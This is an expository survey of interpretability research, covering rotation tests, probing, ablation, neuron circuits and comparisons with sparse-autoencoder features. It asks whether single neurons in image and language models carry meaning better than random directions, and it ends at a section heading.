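For the rotation test, Bau and colleagues used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They drew a random rotation Q of the layer's 256-dimensional space and replaced the activation vector f(x) at each position with Qf(x), which made each new unit a random mixture of all 256 old ones. Then they scored the new units with new thresholds and new labels, so each one could qualify as a detector for any concept in Broden.

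They also rotated the layer part of the way, using fractional powers Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). If Q turned a two-unit layer by 90 degrees, Q^0.5 would turn it by 45 degrees.

The network's accuracy cannot change, because the rotation comes after the ReLU and the next layer can undo it. Brown and colleagues got a higher error because they rotated the layer before its nonlinear function.

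The number of distinct detectors fell as α increased, and at α = 1 it was 80% lower than in the original layer. If Szegedy and colleagues were right about units, a rotation would change which concepts had detectors but not the number of concepts that had them. The result contradicts this strong form of their claim, at least for this layer.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the complete rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one for scenes and one for objects. The number of detectors dropped in both, and it dropped further in the scene network, which had more to begin with. They also checked that a network can learn from a rotated layer. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier that had 50.3% accuracy and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation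 and to 51.7% with one.

One of their examples helps explain how the 2013 pictures could mislead. For the concept "head", the images that most strongly activated a random direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's overlap score over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit. Some random directions do match a concept even by this stricter test, since the rotated layer still had about a fifth as many detectors as the original.

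The test doesn't show whether units are the best directions. A typical weight in a random direction of this layer is about 1/16, so the test compares single units with mixtures of many units. A well-chosen mixture of a few units could match a concept better than any single unit does. The method also needs an activation map, so it can't test AlexNet's fully connected layers.

Training also affects how well concepts line up with units. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations during training, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5% but the number of detectors fell significantly. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the layer's directions. The network still had the ReLUs that give it a privileged basis, so a privileged basis was not enough to keep the number of detectors high.

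### What a matched unit can still be

The concept list is fixed, so a unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets a low score or a poor label. Bau and colleagues took units that people had already found interpretable and asked online raters whether labels described the image patches that activated each unit most. Raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels that people had written for the same layers. Broden has few labels that fit what early units respond to. Even in a later layer, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

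A unit that matches one concept can also respond to others. Among the best-scoring units in GoogLeNet, one was active on both horses and dogs, and another on both jets and white ellipsoids. The method compares each unit with one concept at a time and keeps only the best label, so the count of detectors doesn't show which units respond to several concepts. The overlap score also doesn't show whether the network uses the unit, although ablations in the 2020 study showed that some matched units matter a great deal for particular scenes.

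The threshold also discards 99.5% of a unit's activations. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) included those activations in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recording AlexNet's units on 721,536 images that the network had classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarch butterflies, which would make it a monarch detector by an older standard based only on the top 60. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and the unit's activation was zero for 72 monarchs. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it showed something other than a monarch.

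That last figure is partly due to how rare monarchs are, at about 0.17% of the images. If a unit responded to every monarch and to just 1% of the other images, about 85% of the images it responded to would still not show a monarch. The unit carries information about monarchs, but one can't infer that an image shows a monarch from the unit being active.

Gale and colleagues also examined the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in GoogLeNet and VGG-16, another image classifier. On average, the units were more active for buses than for other things, but they missed many buses or had many false alarms. Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they granted that this depends on how strictly one uses the term. This is compatible with the rotation test, because units can match concepts far better than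 random directions do and still be bad detectors.

### How many units a concept needs

If single units are poor detectors, the network may spread its information about a concept over several units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much combining units helps. They started from masks much like those of Network Dissection and learned a weight for each unit in the layer. A pixel counted as "dog", for example, if the weights of the units whose masks covered it had a positive sum. They compared the resulting mask with that of the best single unit, using one set of images for learning and another for scoring. In a second task, they used each unit's average activation to decide whether the concept appeared in the image.

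In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts when outlining them and for 88.1% when deciding whether they were present. In the first layer, the figures were 91.6% and 87.8%. The comparison favours combinations, since a combination can always match the best unit by giving the others no weight. It should do worse only when it overfits the training images or when learning goes wrong. Most of the concepts for which it did worse had few examples or were very small objects.

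Combining units raised the outlining scores two- to fourfold in networks trained with human labels. It raised them five- to sixfold in self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks such as predicting the sound that goes with an image. Self-supervised networks therefore seem to spread the same concepts over more units.

Fong and Vedaldi then limited how many units a combination could use. Outlining a concept worked best with 8 of the layer's 256 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Accuracy at deciding whether a concept was present stopped improving at about 50 units for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes. A typical concept thus needs more than one unit but far fewer than the whole layer.

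Units that did well alone also tended to get large weights in the combination. In the last layer, this correlation was statistically significant for about 82% of concepts. The useful directions therefore give more weight to the units that Network Dissection would pick out, and are not arbitrary rotations of the layer. But the same unit often serves several concepts. Some sharing is unavoidable, because the 682 concepts in the outlining task outnumber the units in every layer. However, many units were never the best one for any concept, so there was more sharing than necessary.

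### Sparse probing in language models

For language models, researchers can label text instead of pixels. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a passage is in French. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to k neurons from one MLP layer and tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models of different sizes.

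Each probe's score is its F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A probe with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 gets 0.72. Using the best layer for each property, probes on one well-chosen neuron averaged 0.83, and probes on eight averaged about 0.90. With randomly chosen neurons, the averages were 0.57 for one and 0.76 for eight. So one well-chosen neuron is often nearly as good as eight, but the score for eight random neurons shows that a lot of information about these properties is available almost anywhere.

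The figures for randomly chosen neurons don't show how well random directions would do. Gurnee and colleagues tested this separately, using compound words such as "social security" in the early layers of a model with a billion weights. They multiplied the activations by a random matrix and compared the best 50 of the resulting directions with the best 50 neurons. The neurons predicted the compound words better. This agrees with the rotation test, which used a very different kind of network, although it covers only one kind of property and a few layers.

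However, the neurons in those layers were not individually meaningful. One neuron picked out a compound word almost perfectly in the test set, but responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases in ordinary text. Individual neurons can therefore be better predictors than random directions even when each is highly polysemantic.

The middle layers contained cleaner examples. One neuron was active on French text, and another was active on the word "return" only in code written in the programming language Go. Gurnee and colleagues thought that each of these neurons responded to a single thing, but stressed how hard this is to prove, since a neuron may also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample. A good score can also mislead. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the full text. Most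 of the rest were on section headings, which were rare among the negative examples in the test.

Properties that need many neurons are also hard to interpret. A probe for "living female soccer player" might need three neurons because the model mixes its features, or because the model has a dedicated neuron for each part of the description. The same ambiguity affects the counts in *Net2Vec*, where an object may need 16 units partly because it has many parts. For some properties, no small set of neurons was enough. For example, a probe for false statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons.

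### Selectivity in newer models

These studies used networks that are small or old by current standards. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), Knauer and Rodner looked for neurons devoted to a single concept in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records of emergency patients and four outcomes to predict, such as admission to hospital. They used diagnosis codes as the concepts and checked 2,304 neurons, 192 in each of 12 layers.

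They first ranked the neurons by how much information each carried about a given diagnosis. A neuron's surprisal for that diagnosis is −log p, where p is the share of neurons that carry at least as much information. Its selectivity is its surprisal for the diagnosis divided by the sum of its surprisals for all diagnoses. If a neuron's surprisals for three diagnoses were 6, 1 and 1, its selectivity for the first would be 6/8, or 0.75. A neuron that responded to only one diagnosis would score close to 1.

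Most neurons were neither informative nor selective. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron linked to congenital malformations, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. For each outcome they also tested the neuron with the best balance of surprisal and selectivity, and the result was statistically significant for two of the four outcomes. Even this moderate result needs some caution, because the measure depends on ranks, and some neuron always ranks first, even if it carries little information. The significance test also treats the scores as independent, although scores for neurons in the same network and for related diagnoses are not. Knauer and Rodner did not compare the neurons with random directions.

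At least some neurons in large language and vision models are far more selective. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied "Rosetta neurons", which recur in separately trained models. They ran two models on the same inputs and kept a pair of neurons if each one's activations correlated most strongly with the other's. One such neuron, in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, was active on JavaScript. When they used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages, it achieved an F1 of 0.98. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. JavaScript was a small part of the collection, so a neuron that scored 0.98 must have produced few false alarms of the kind that Gale and colleagues found. But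 the researchers chose this neuron for a demonstration, and a typical Rosetta neuron may be much less selective.

For the broader population, they used indirect measures. In language models, they checked whether a neuron's output weights pointed towards a small set of words. In vision models, they had GPT-5.4 judge whether a neuron's top 20 images shared a single visual feature. This second measure has the usual weakness of relying on top images. By both measures, Rosetta neurons became more selective as models grew, in language models of up to 30 billion weights and vision models of up to 5 billion. The other neurons stayed unselective in language models and became less selective in vision models.

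Rosetta neurons also make up a smaller share of all neurons in larger models. Their number grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many Rosetta neurons.

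## Switching units off and measuring the effect

A neuron that is active on JavaScript and almost nothing else may still do nothing for the model. Later layers might give it tiny weights, or hundreds of other neurons might supply the same information. Ablation, or switching a unit off, tests whether the network uses the unit, not what it responds to.

A unit's effect on the output can be smaller or larger than its match to a concept suggests. Suppose two units feed the score for "dog" with weights of 0.01 and 2. The first has the value 3 on every dog image and 0 on all others, so it detects dogs perfectly, but removing it lowers the dog score by only 0.03. The second is active on dogs, staircases and half of all other images, so it matches no single concept, but removing it lowers the dog score by 2 wherever its value is 1.

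The measured effect also depends on the value that replaces the unit's output. If a unit normally stays between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never received in training, and some of the damage may come from that alone. Setting it to its average of 5 keeps it in its normal range and removes only the information carried by its variation. But a unit that always equals 5 would then appear to do nothing, even if later layers depend on that constant.

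### Networks that memorise

A network can fit wrong labels in its training set only by memorising them, which doesn't help it with new images. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained networks on data with different fractions of corrupted labels, so that some had to memorise more than others. They removed units at random and measured the effect on the output.

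Here, a "single direction" means one unit or any fixed mixture of units. Networks that memorised more relied more on single directions, so switching some of them off reduced accuracy more. This reliance also predicted how well networks trained on correct labels would do on new data, across different training settings and at different points in training. One plausible reason is that a general rule can draw on many overlapping cues, whereas a memorised label depends on whatever distinguishes one image from the others.

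Morcos and colleagues also asked whether units that favour one class matter more than others. Their measure of class selectivity compares a unit's mean activation a on images of one class with its mean activation b on all other classes:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b).

A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5 for bedrooms, and one that is active only on bedrooms has a selectivity of 1. A unit's overall score is its highest selectivity for any class. This score poorly predicted how much the network's performance depended on the unit. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well. DeepMind, where they worked, wrote in its summary (2018) that individual neurons "may be much less important than a first glance may suggest".

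That was awkward for researchers who looked for units with clear meanings, since the units that were easiest to describe seemed to matter no more than the rest. However, the selectivity score is a ratio, so it ignores how strongly a unit is active. For example, averages of 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.5. The score ignores the unit's outgoing weights too, so a selective unit can have almost no effect on the output.

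Networks trained with batch normalisation relied less on single directions, partly because their units were less selective. This fits the earlier finding that batch normalisation reduces the number of concept detectors. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced reliance on single directions only up to a point.

### Losses on particular classes

Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so a large loss on one class may barely change it. In a test with 365 equally common classes, a network that loses 23 percentage points on a single class loses only 0.06 points overall. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the loss on each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet and a deeper classifier, ResNet18, on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet and on the 365 scene classes of the Places dataset.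 Then they switched off one unit at a time and tested the network on held-out images.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. In the three convolutional layers plotted for this network, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

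The largest of 365 per-class drops in accuracy will look large partly because it was picked as the largest. Places has 200 test images per class, so a drop of 10 points means 20 images, and any disturbance will cause more borderline images to be misclassified in some classes than in others. A control is therefore needed, and Zhou and colleagues used random directions, the same control as in 2013.

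They ablated a random direction by rotating the layer's activations, setting one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotating back. In the two-unit layer described earlier, the activation vector (3, 1) has a value of 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction leaves (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), whose value along the direction is zero. A rotation preserves length, so the rotated coordinates have the same total squared activation as the original units. On average, the random ablations therefore removed as much squared activation as the single-unit ones.

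Switching off a single unit still reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than switching off a random mixture of units did, in both AlexNet and ResNet18. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but Zhou and colleagues had to magnify the scale of that graph 1,000 times to show the difference. Unlike Network Dissection, the experiment provides evidence against the 2013 claim without needing a list of concepts. The network's decisions about particular classes depend more on its units than on random mixtures of them.

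Both ablation studies measured the loss in overall accuracy, and both found that a unit's selectivity predicts it poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' scene-trained AlexNet, switching off more selective units even tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but it also tended to cause a larger loss on the class most affected. The total size of a unit's weights, which the selectivity score leaves out, predicted both kinds of loss.

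A unit's match with labelled concepts also helped to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was switched off. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies of the scene network, using each unit's overlap scores from Network Dissection. For units in two other copies, it picked the correct class 39% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. The concept scores therefore carry information about what a unit does for the network, although the prediction was still wrong for most units.

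### Twenty units for a ski resort

Even removing the waterfall unit didn't reduce the network's accuracy on waterfalls to zero, so Zhou and colleagues removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy on the class fell by 28 points after the first five removals and by more than 40 after the first ten. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

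In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues switched off units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier, which has 512 units, by forcing their output to zero without retraining the network. For each type of scene, they measured how well the network could tell it from all the others, weighting the two groups equally so that guessing would score 50%. They ranked the units by how much removing them hurt performance on the training images, then measured the losses on other images, because using the same images for both steps would exaggerate the losses.

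The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing just these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing larger groups gave these results:

| Units removed from the layer | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
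| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

So 20 units were nearly enough to recognise a ski resort, and the network could hardly do it without them. Removing the other 492 units ruined the recognition of most other scenes. The rest of the classes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the other 492 instead reduced accuracy by only 3.6 points.

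The units that matched labelled concepts best tended to be important to many classes, while units important to only one class or none matched less well. A snow unit might be active in ski resorts, ice fields and mountain scenes, which gives it low selectivity for any one of them even though its meaning is clear. Class selectivity is therefore a poor measure of whether a unit has a clear meaning, and the result of Morcos and colleagues is weak evidence about units that represent parts of a scene.

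In a network that generates images, the effect of an ablation is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a network that generates pictures of churches, and more than half of the tree pixels disappeared. Other objects stayed as they were, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings, but only in reasonable places, such as where a window had been, and not in the sky. The effect of these units thus depends on what the rest of the network is computing at that spot.

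These experiments concern small groups of units, but other directions in activation space might separate the network's functions better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. It reports that explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than those based on principal components.

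### A small circuit for subject and verb

A language model has no short list of classes, so researchers usually pick a narrow task and ask how small a part of the model can perform it. They call such a part a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the open model Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". Their sentences followed four templates, some with another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it.

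The score m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Let C be the circuit and C̄ all the neurons outside it. Arora and colleagues measured m in four conditions:

- m(M), with the full model M running normally;
- m(∅), with all the neurons set to their averages;
- m(C), with only the neurons in the circuit running normally;
- m(C̄), with only the neurons outside the circuit running normally.

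They then averaged the scores over the test sentences and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

If the full model scores 5 and the fully ablated one scores 1, a circuit that scores 4.8 by itself has a faithfulness of 3.8/4, or 0.95. If the model scores 1.2 without the circuit, completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a low value means that the circuit leaves little out.

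Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, too many to ablate in every combination. Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect on m by multiplying the change in its activation between a pair of sentences by the slope of m with respect to that activation. If a neuron goes from 0.5 on "The parent" to 2.0 on "The parents" and the slope is 0.4, its estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. They ranked the neurons by this estimate and took the top k as the circuit.

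The slope changes with the activation, so there are several ways to compute it. A standard method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two activations. A newer one, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear functions with straight-line approximations that fit the particular input, and needs only one calculation. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. This counts a neuron separately at each word position, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. Arora and colleagues used the approximations only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

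They also built circuits from the coordinates of the MLP's output. The MLP computes this output by multiplying its neurons' activations by a weight matrix, then adds it to the residual stream. Using Integrated Gradients for both, they found that circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates, although each layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates.

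They hypothesize that the gap arises because the neurons form a privileged basis and the output coordinates don't. This could affect the size of a circuit. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and output weights of (0.3, −0.5, 0.4), so it adds (0.6, −1.0, 0.8) to the output. A circuit made of neurons can include this contribution with one entry, but a circuit made of output coordinates needs all three. Each of those coordinates also contains contributions from every other active neuron, including any unrelated to verbs.

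Each output coordinate is a fixed mixture of neurons, so this is roughly the 2013 comparison repeated with ablation, and here the neurons did much better than the mixtures. But the mixtures are not random, and there are fewer mixtures than neurons. Randomly rotating the neurons' activations, as Zhou and colleagues did with image classifiers, would be a cleaner test. The result is also consistent with the BERT study, where coordinates and random directions performed almost equally.

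Earlier work on circuits judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against a baseline of output coordinates, which made neurons look worse than they are. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits with Integrated Gradients, but about the same size with RelP. Results were broadly similar in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

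Subject-verb agreement is a simple task with only two possible answers per sentence. The circuit also contains only MLP neurons, so it doesn't show how the attention layers carry information from the subject to the verb. Arora and colleagues also tested a harder task, in which the model has to work out which state a city is in before naming that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as going from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. Most neuron activity seems to matter little on ordinary text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in another model and raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

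### What a neuron adds to the output

Ablation can show that a neuron matters without showing what it contributes. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its current activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) read these output vectors directly and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

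To turn a vector into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced it a few months earlier to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each number at one point in the model changes when a number at an earlier point changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) points out that some positions give very noisy slopes that corrupt the average, so individual readings can be wrong.

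One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron makes the same contribution, adding "John", when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see hacking tools and the New Testament and would probably call the neuron polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

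Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a much more favourable picture of single neurons than the one from top examples, but it only covers concepts added at the same time. When a neuron's activation is negative, it adds the reverse of its vector, as the "John" neuron does. A neuron could therefore add one concept in some contexts and a different one in others without adding both at once. The lens also works best for contributions that correspond to words, and some contributions may not.

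Whether the "John" neuron has a single meaning is also debatable. It adds one name, but the name belongs to an evangelist in one case and a piece of software in the other. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use several different criteria for a unit with a single meaning. One is that the unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, and another is that it plays a single causal role. The "John" neuron fails the first criterion but arguably meets the second.

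Szegedy and colleagues judged units only by the images that excited them, so Shone and Dunlap's result doesn't directly contradict their 2013 claim. It suggests that many neurons look confusing because people have examined their inputs and neglected their outputs.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity of meaning, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This agrees with the probing results, where a well-chosen neuron did well but eight together did better.

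Neurons did better at changing a model's behaviour. Researchers often change behaviour by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers, to the residual stream to push the model towards some topic or manner. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model itself applies only in certain contexts. They found that neurons' output vectors worked about as well for steering as vectors from trained methods.

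### When other units compensate

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider facts readable even though no single neuron holds one. Ablating one neuron at a time would miss most of the neurons that help recall a fact, because the remaining neurons can still produce the right answer.

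Suppose two units, a and b, both take the value 1 on dogs and 0 otherwise, and the next layer computes the smaller of a + b and 1. On a dog, the result is 1. Removing either unit alone leaves it at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who ablated the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Measuring completeness as well as faithfulness can reveal such a backup. If the circuit consists of a alone and ablation sets units to zero, its faithfulness is 1 because a can do the job without b, and its completeness is also 1 because b can do the job without a. The circuit of about 200 neurons had a completeness close to 0, so no other MLP neurons took over in those tests. Single-unit ablations of image classifiers don't include this check, so a unit that seemed unimportant to Morcos and colleagues or to Zhou and colleagues may have had a backup.

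The damage from removing a unit depends partly on training, because training with some units switched off can make backups more common. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of the scene network with dropout on its last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of that layer's units in each batch. Removing any one of those units then reduced accuracy on particular classes much less than it did without dropout. The units also matched fewer labelled concepts, and the network's overall accuracy was 2% lower. In the layer below, which had no dropout, single units became more important to particular classes.

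According to Bau and colleagues, researchers compressing networks have removed many units and recovered the overall accuracy by retraining the rest. So if removing a unit without retraining causes a large drop in accuracy, the network as currently trained depends on that unit, but another network could do the same task without it.

A model may also answer wrongly while still containing the information. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Ablation could likewise make a model get a fact wrong by blocking one route to the answer, while the fact remains in the model.

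Experiments that intervene on a network still need a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to cases in which causal analyses, like the simpler methods before them, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Researchers looking for circuits therefore need to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model.

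## Writing a description of a neuron and testing it

Ablation can show that a model depends on a neuron. To understand a model through its neurons, a researcher also has to describe what each one does and check that the description is right. People can do both, but a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so since 2023 researchers have often used language models instead, as in the tests of sparse autoencoders described earlier. One model writes a sentence about when the neuron fires, meaning when its activation is high. A second model, the judge, uses that sentence to predict which new passages make the neuron fire. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

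### Choosing the passages for the test

The score depends heavily on which new passages the judge is given. Suppose a neuron fires only on passages about violins, and its description is "stringed instruments". The judge gets 50 passages on which the neuron fires and 50 on which it doesn't, and answers yes whenever a passage is about a stringed instrument. It is right about all 50 violin passages. If the other 50 come from random web pages, perhaps one is about a guitar, so the judge is right about 49 and its accuracy is 99%. If the other 50 are all about guitars, cellos and harps, the judge is wrong about all 50 and its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. With the correct description, "violins", it would score about 100% on both tests.

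Testing a description on random text therefore reveals whether it names the wrong subject, but not whether it is too broad. Testing it on closely related text reveals both, although someone has to decide what counts as closely related.

The judge's accuracy also depends on which firing passages are chosen. Suppose another neuron, described as "violins", fires strongly on violins and less strongly on tax forms. If all 50 firing passages come from the top of the neuron's range, they are all about violins and the judge does almost perfectly. If 20 of them are about tax forms, the judge misses those and its accuracy drops to 80%, even against random text. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same problem with photographs when they replaced the images that excited a unit most with ones that excited it slightly less.

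Accuracy on equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages is also a poor measure of false alarms in ordinary text, where firing passages can be rare. If a neuron fires on 1% of passages and the judge labels 95% of each kind correctly, only about 16% of the passages it labels as firing actually are.

In a stricter version of the test, the judge predicts the activation at every word, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. If the real activations on a four-word sentence are 0, 0, 4 and 0, the prediction 0, 0, 8, 0 gets a perfect score of 1, because correlation ignores scale. The prediction 0, 4, 0, 0 has the peak one word too early and scores −0.33.

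### Neurons against learned features

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used the stricter version in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write descriptions of the roughly 307,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL (2019) and simulate the neurons' activations from those descriptions. Only a little over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. Shone and Dunlap list the poor fit of such descriptions among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. But a low score could mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 missed it, or that the simulation went wrong despite a good description.

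Later that year, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The researchers trained a language model with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

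Some of that gap could come from dividing the same activity more finely. The neuron that responds to four kinds of text gets a poor rating because no short phrase covers all four. Four features that split its activity would each get an excellent rating, even if together they carried no more information than the neuron and a list of its four subjects. But a feature is a direction across many neurons, so a Korean feature can also combine evidence from several neurons and identify Korean text more reliably than any one of them. An average rating per unit doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each advantage.

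The post *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* added random directions and principal components to this kind of comparison. Learned features got better description scores than neurons and random directions. The first 30 or so of 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were not noticeably better than neurons. This fits the AlexNet user study in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which compared only the most important components with the most important neurons.

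The post also addressed an unfair advantage of SAE features, their built-in threshold. The encoder adds a constant, almost always negative, and then applies a ReLU. With a constant of −0.5, the values 0.2, 0.4 and 3 become 0, 0 and 2.5, so the description only has to account for the strong value. The features still beat neurons and random directions when the constant was removed, so the threshold doesn't explain their whole lead.

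In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the comparison on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Every earlier MLP layer adds its output to that stream, so a feature there could be a copy of an earlier neuron. To check, they correlated a random sample of features from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When they looked at what the best-matching neurons responded to, they found almost no resemblance to the features.

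That result rules out a feature being a copy of a single neuron, but not its being a combination of a few neurons. The sum of 12 uncorrelated neurons that vary equally has a correlation of only 0.29 with each of them. *Net2Vec* found groups of about that size for many concepts in image classifiers, so a feature with no matching neuron could still have a fairly short description in terms of neurons.

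To compare the interpretability of neurons and features, Templeton and colleagues first inspected 50 random units of each kind by hand. The neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 of each and predict their activations on held-out text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for features on average. Claude 3 Opus also rated how well a description matched the text that had made the unit fire, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Features again scored higher than neurons, which this time came from the layer just before the SAE.

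This last rating measures specificity, which is whether the described subject is present when the unit fires. It doesn't measure sensitivity, which is whether the unit fires whenever the subject is present. The description "stringed instruments" would score high on specificity for the violin neuron, because every passage that excites the neuron is about a stringed instrument, but low on sensitivity, because the neuron doesn't fire on passages about guitars. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity, since it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the subject, which is hard to generate.

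These comparisons are strong evidence that learned features are easier to describe than single neurons, at least with the tools of 2023 and 2024. A gap between two kinds of unit in the same model is also more informative than a high score alone, since Heap and colleagues got similar scores from SAEs on trained and untrained models. But Szegedy and colleagues asked whether units are better than random directions, and units could easily score higher than random directions but lower than learned features.

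### Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

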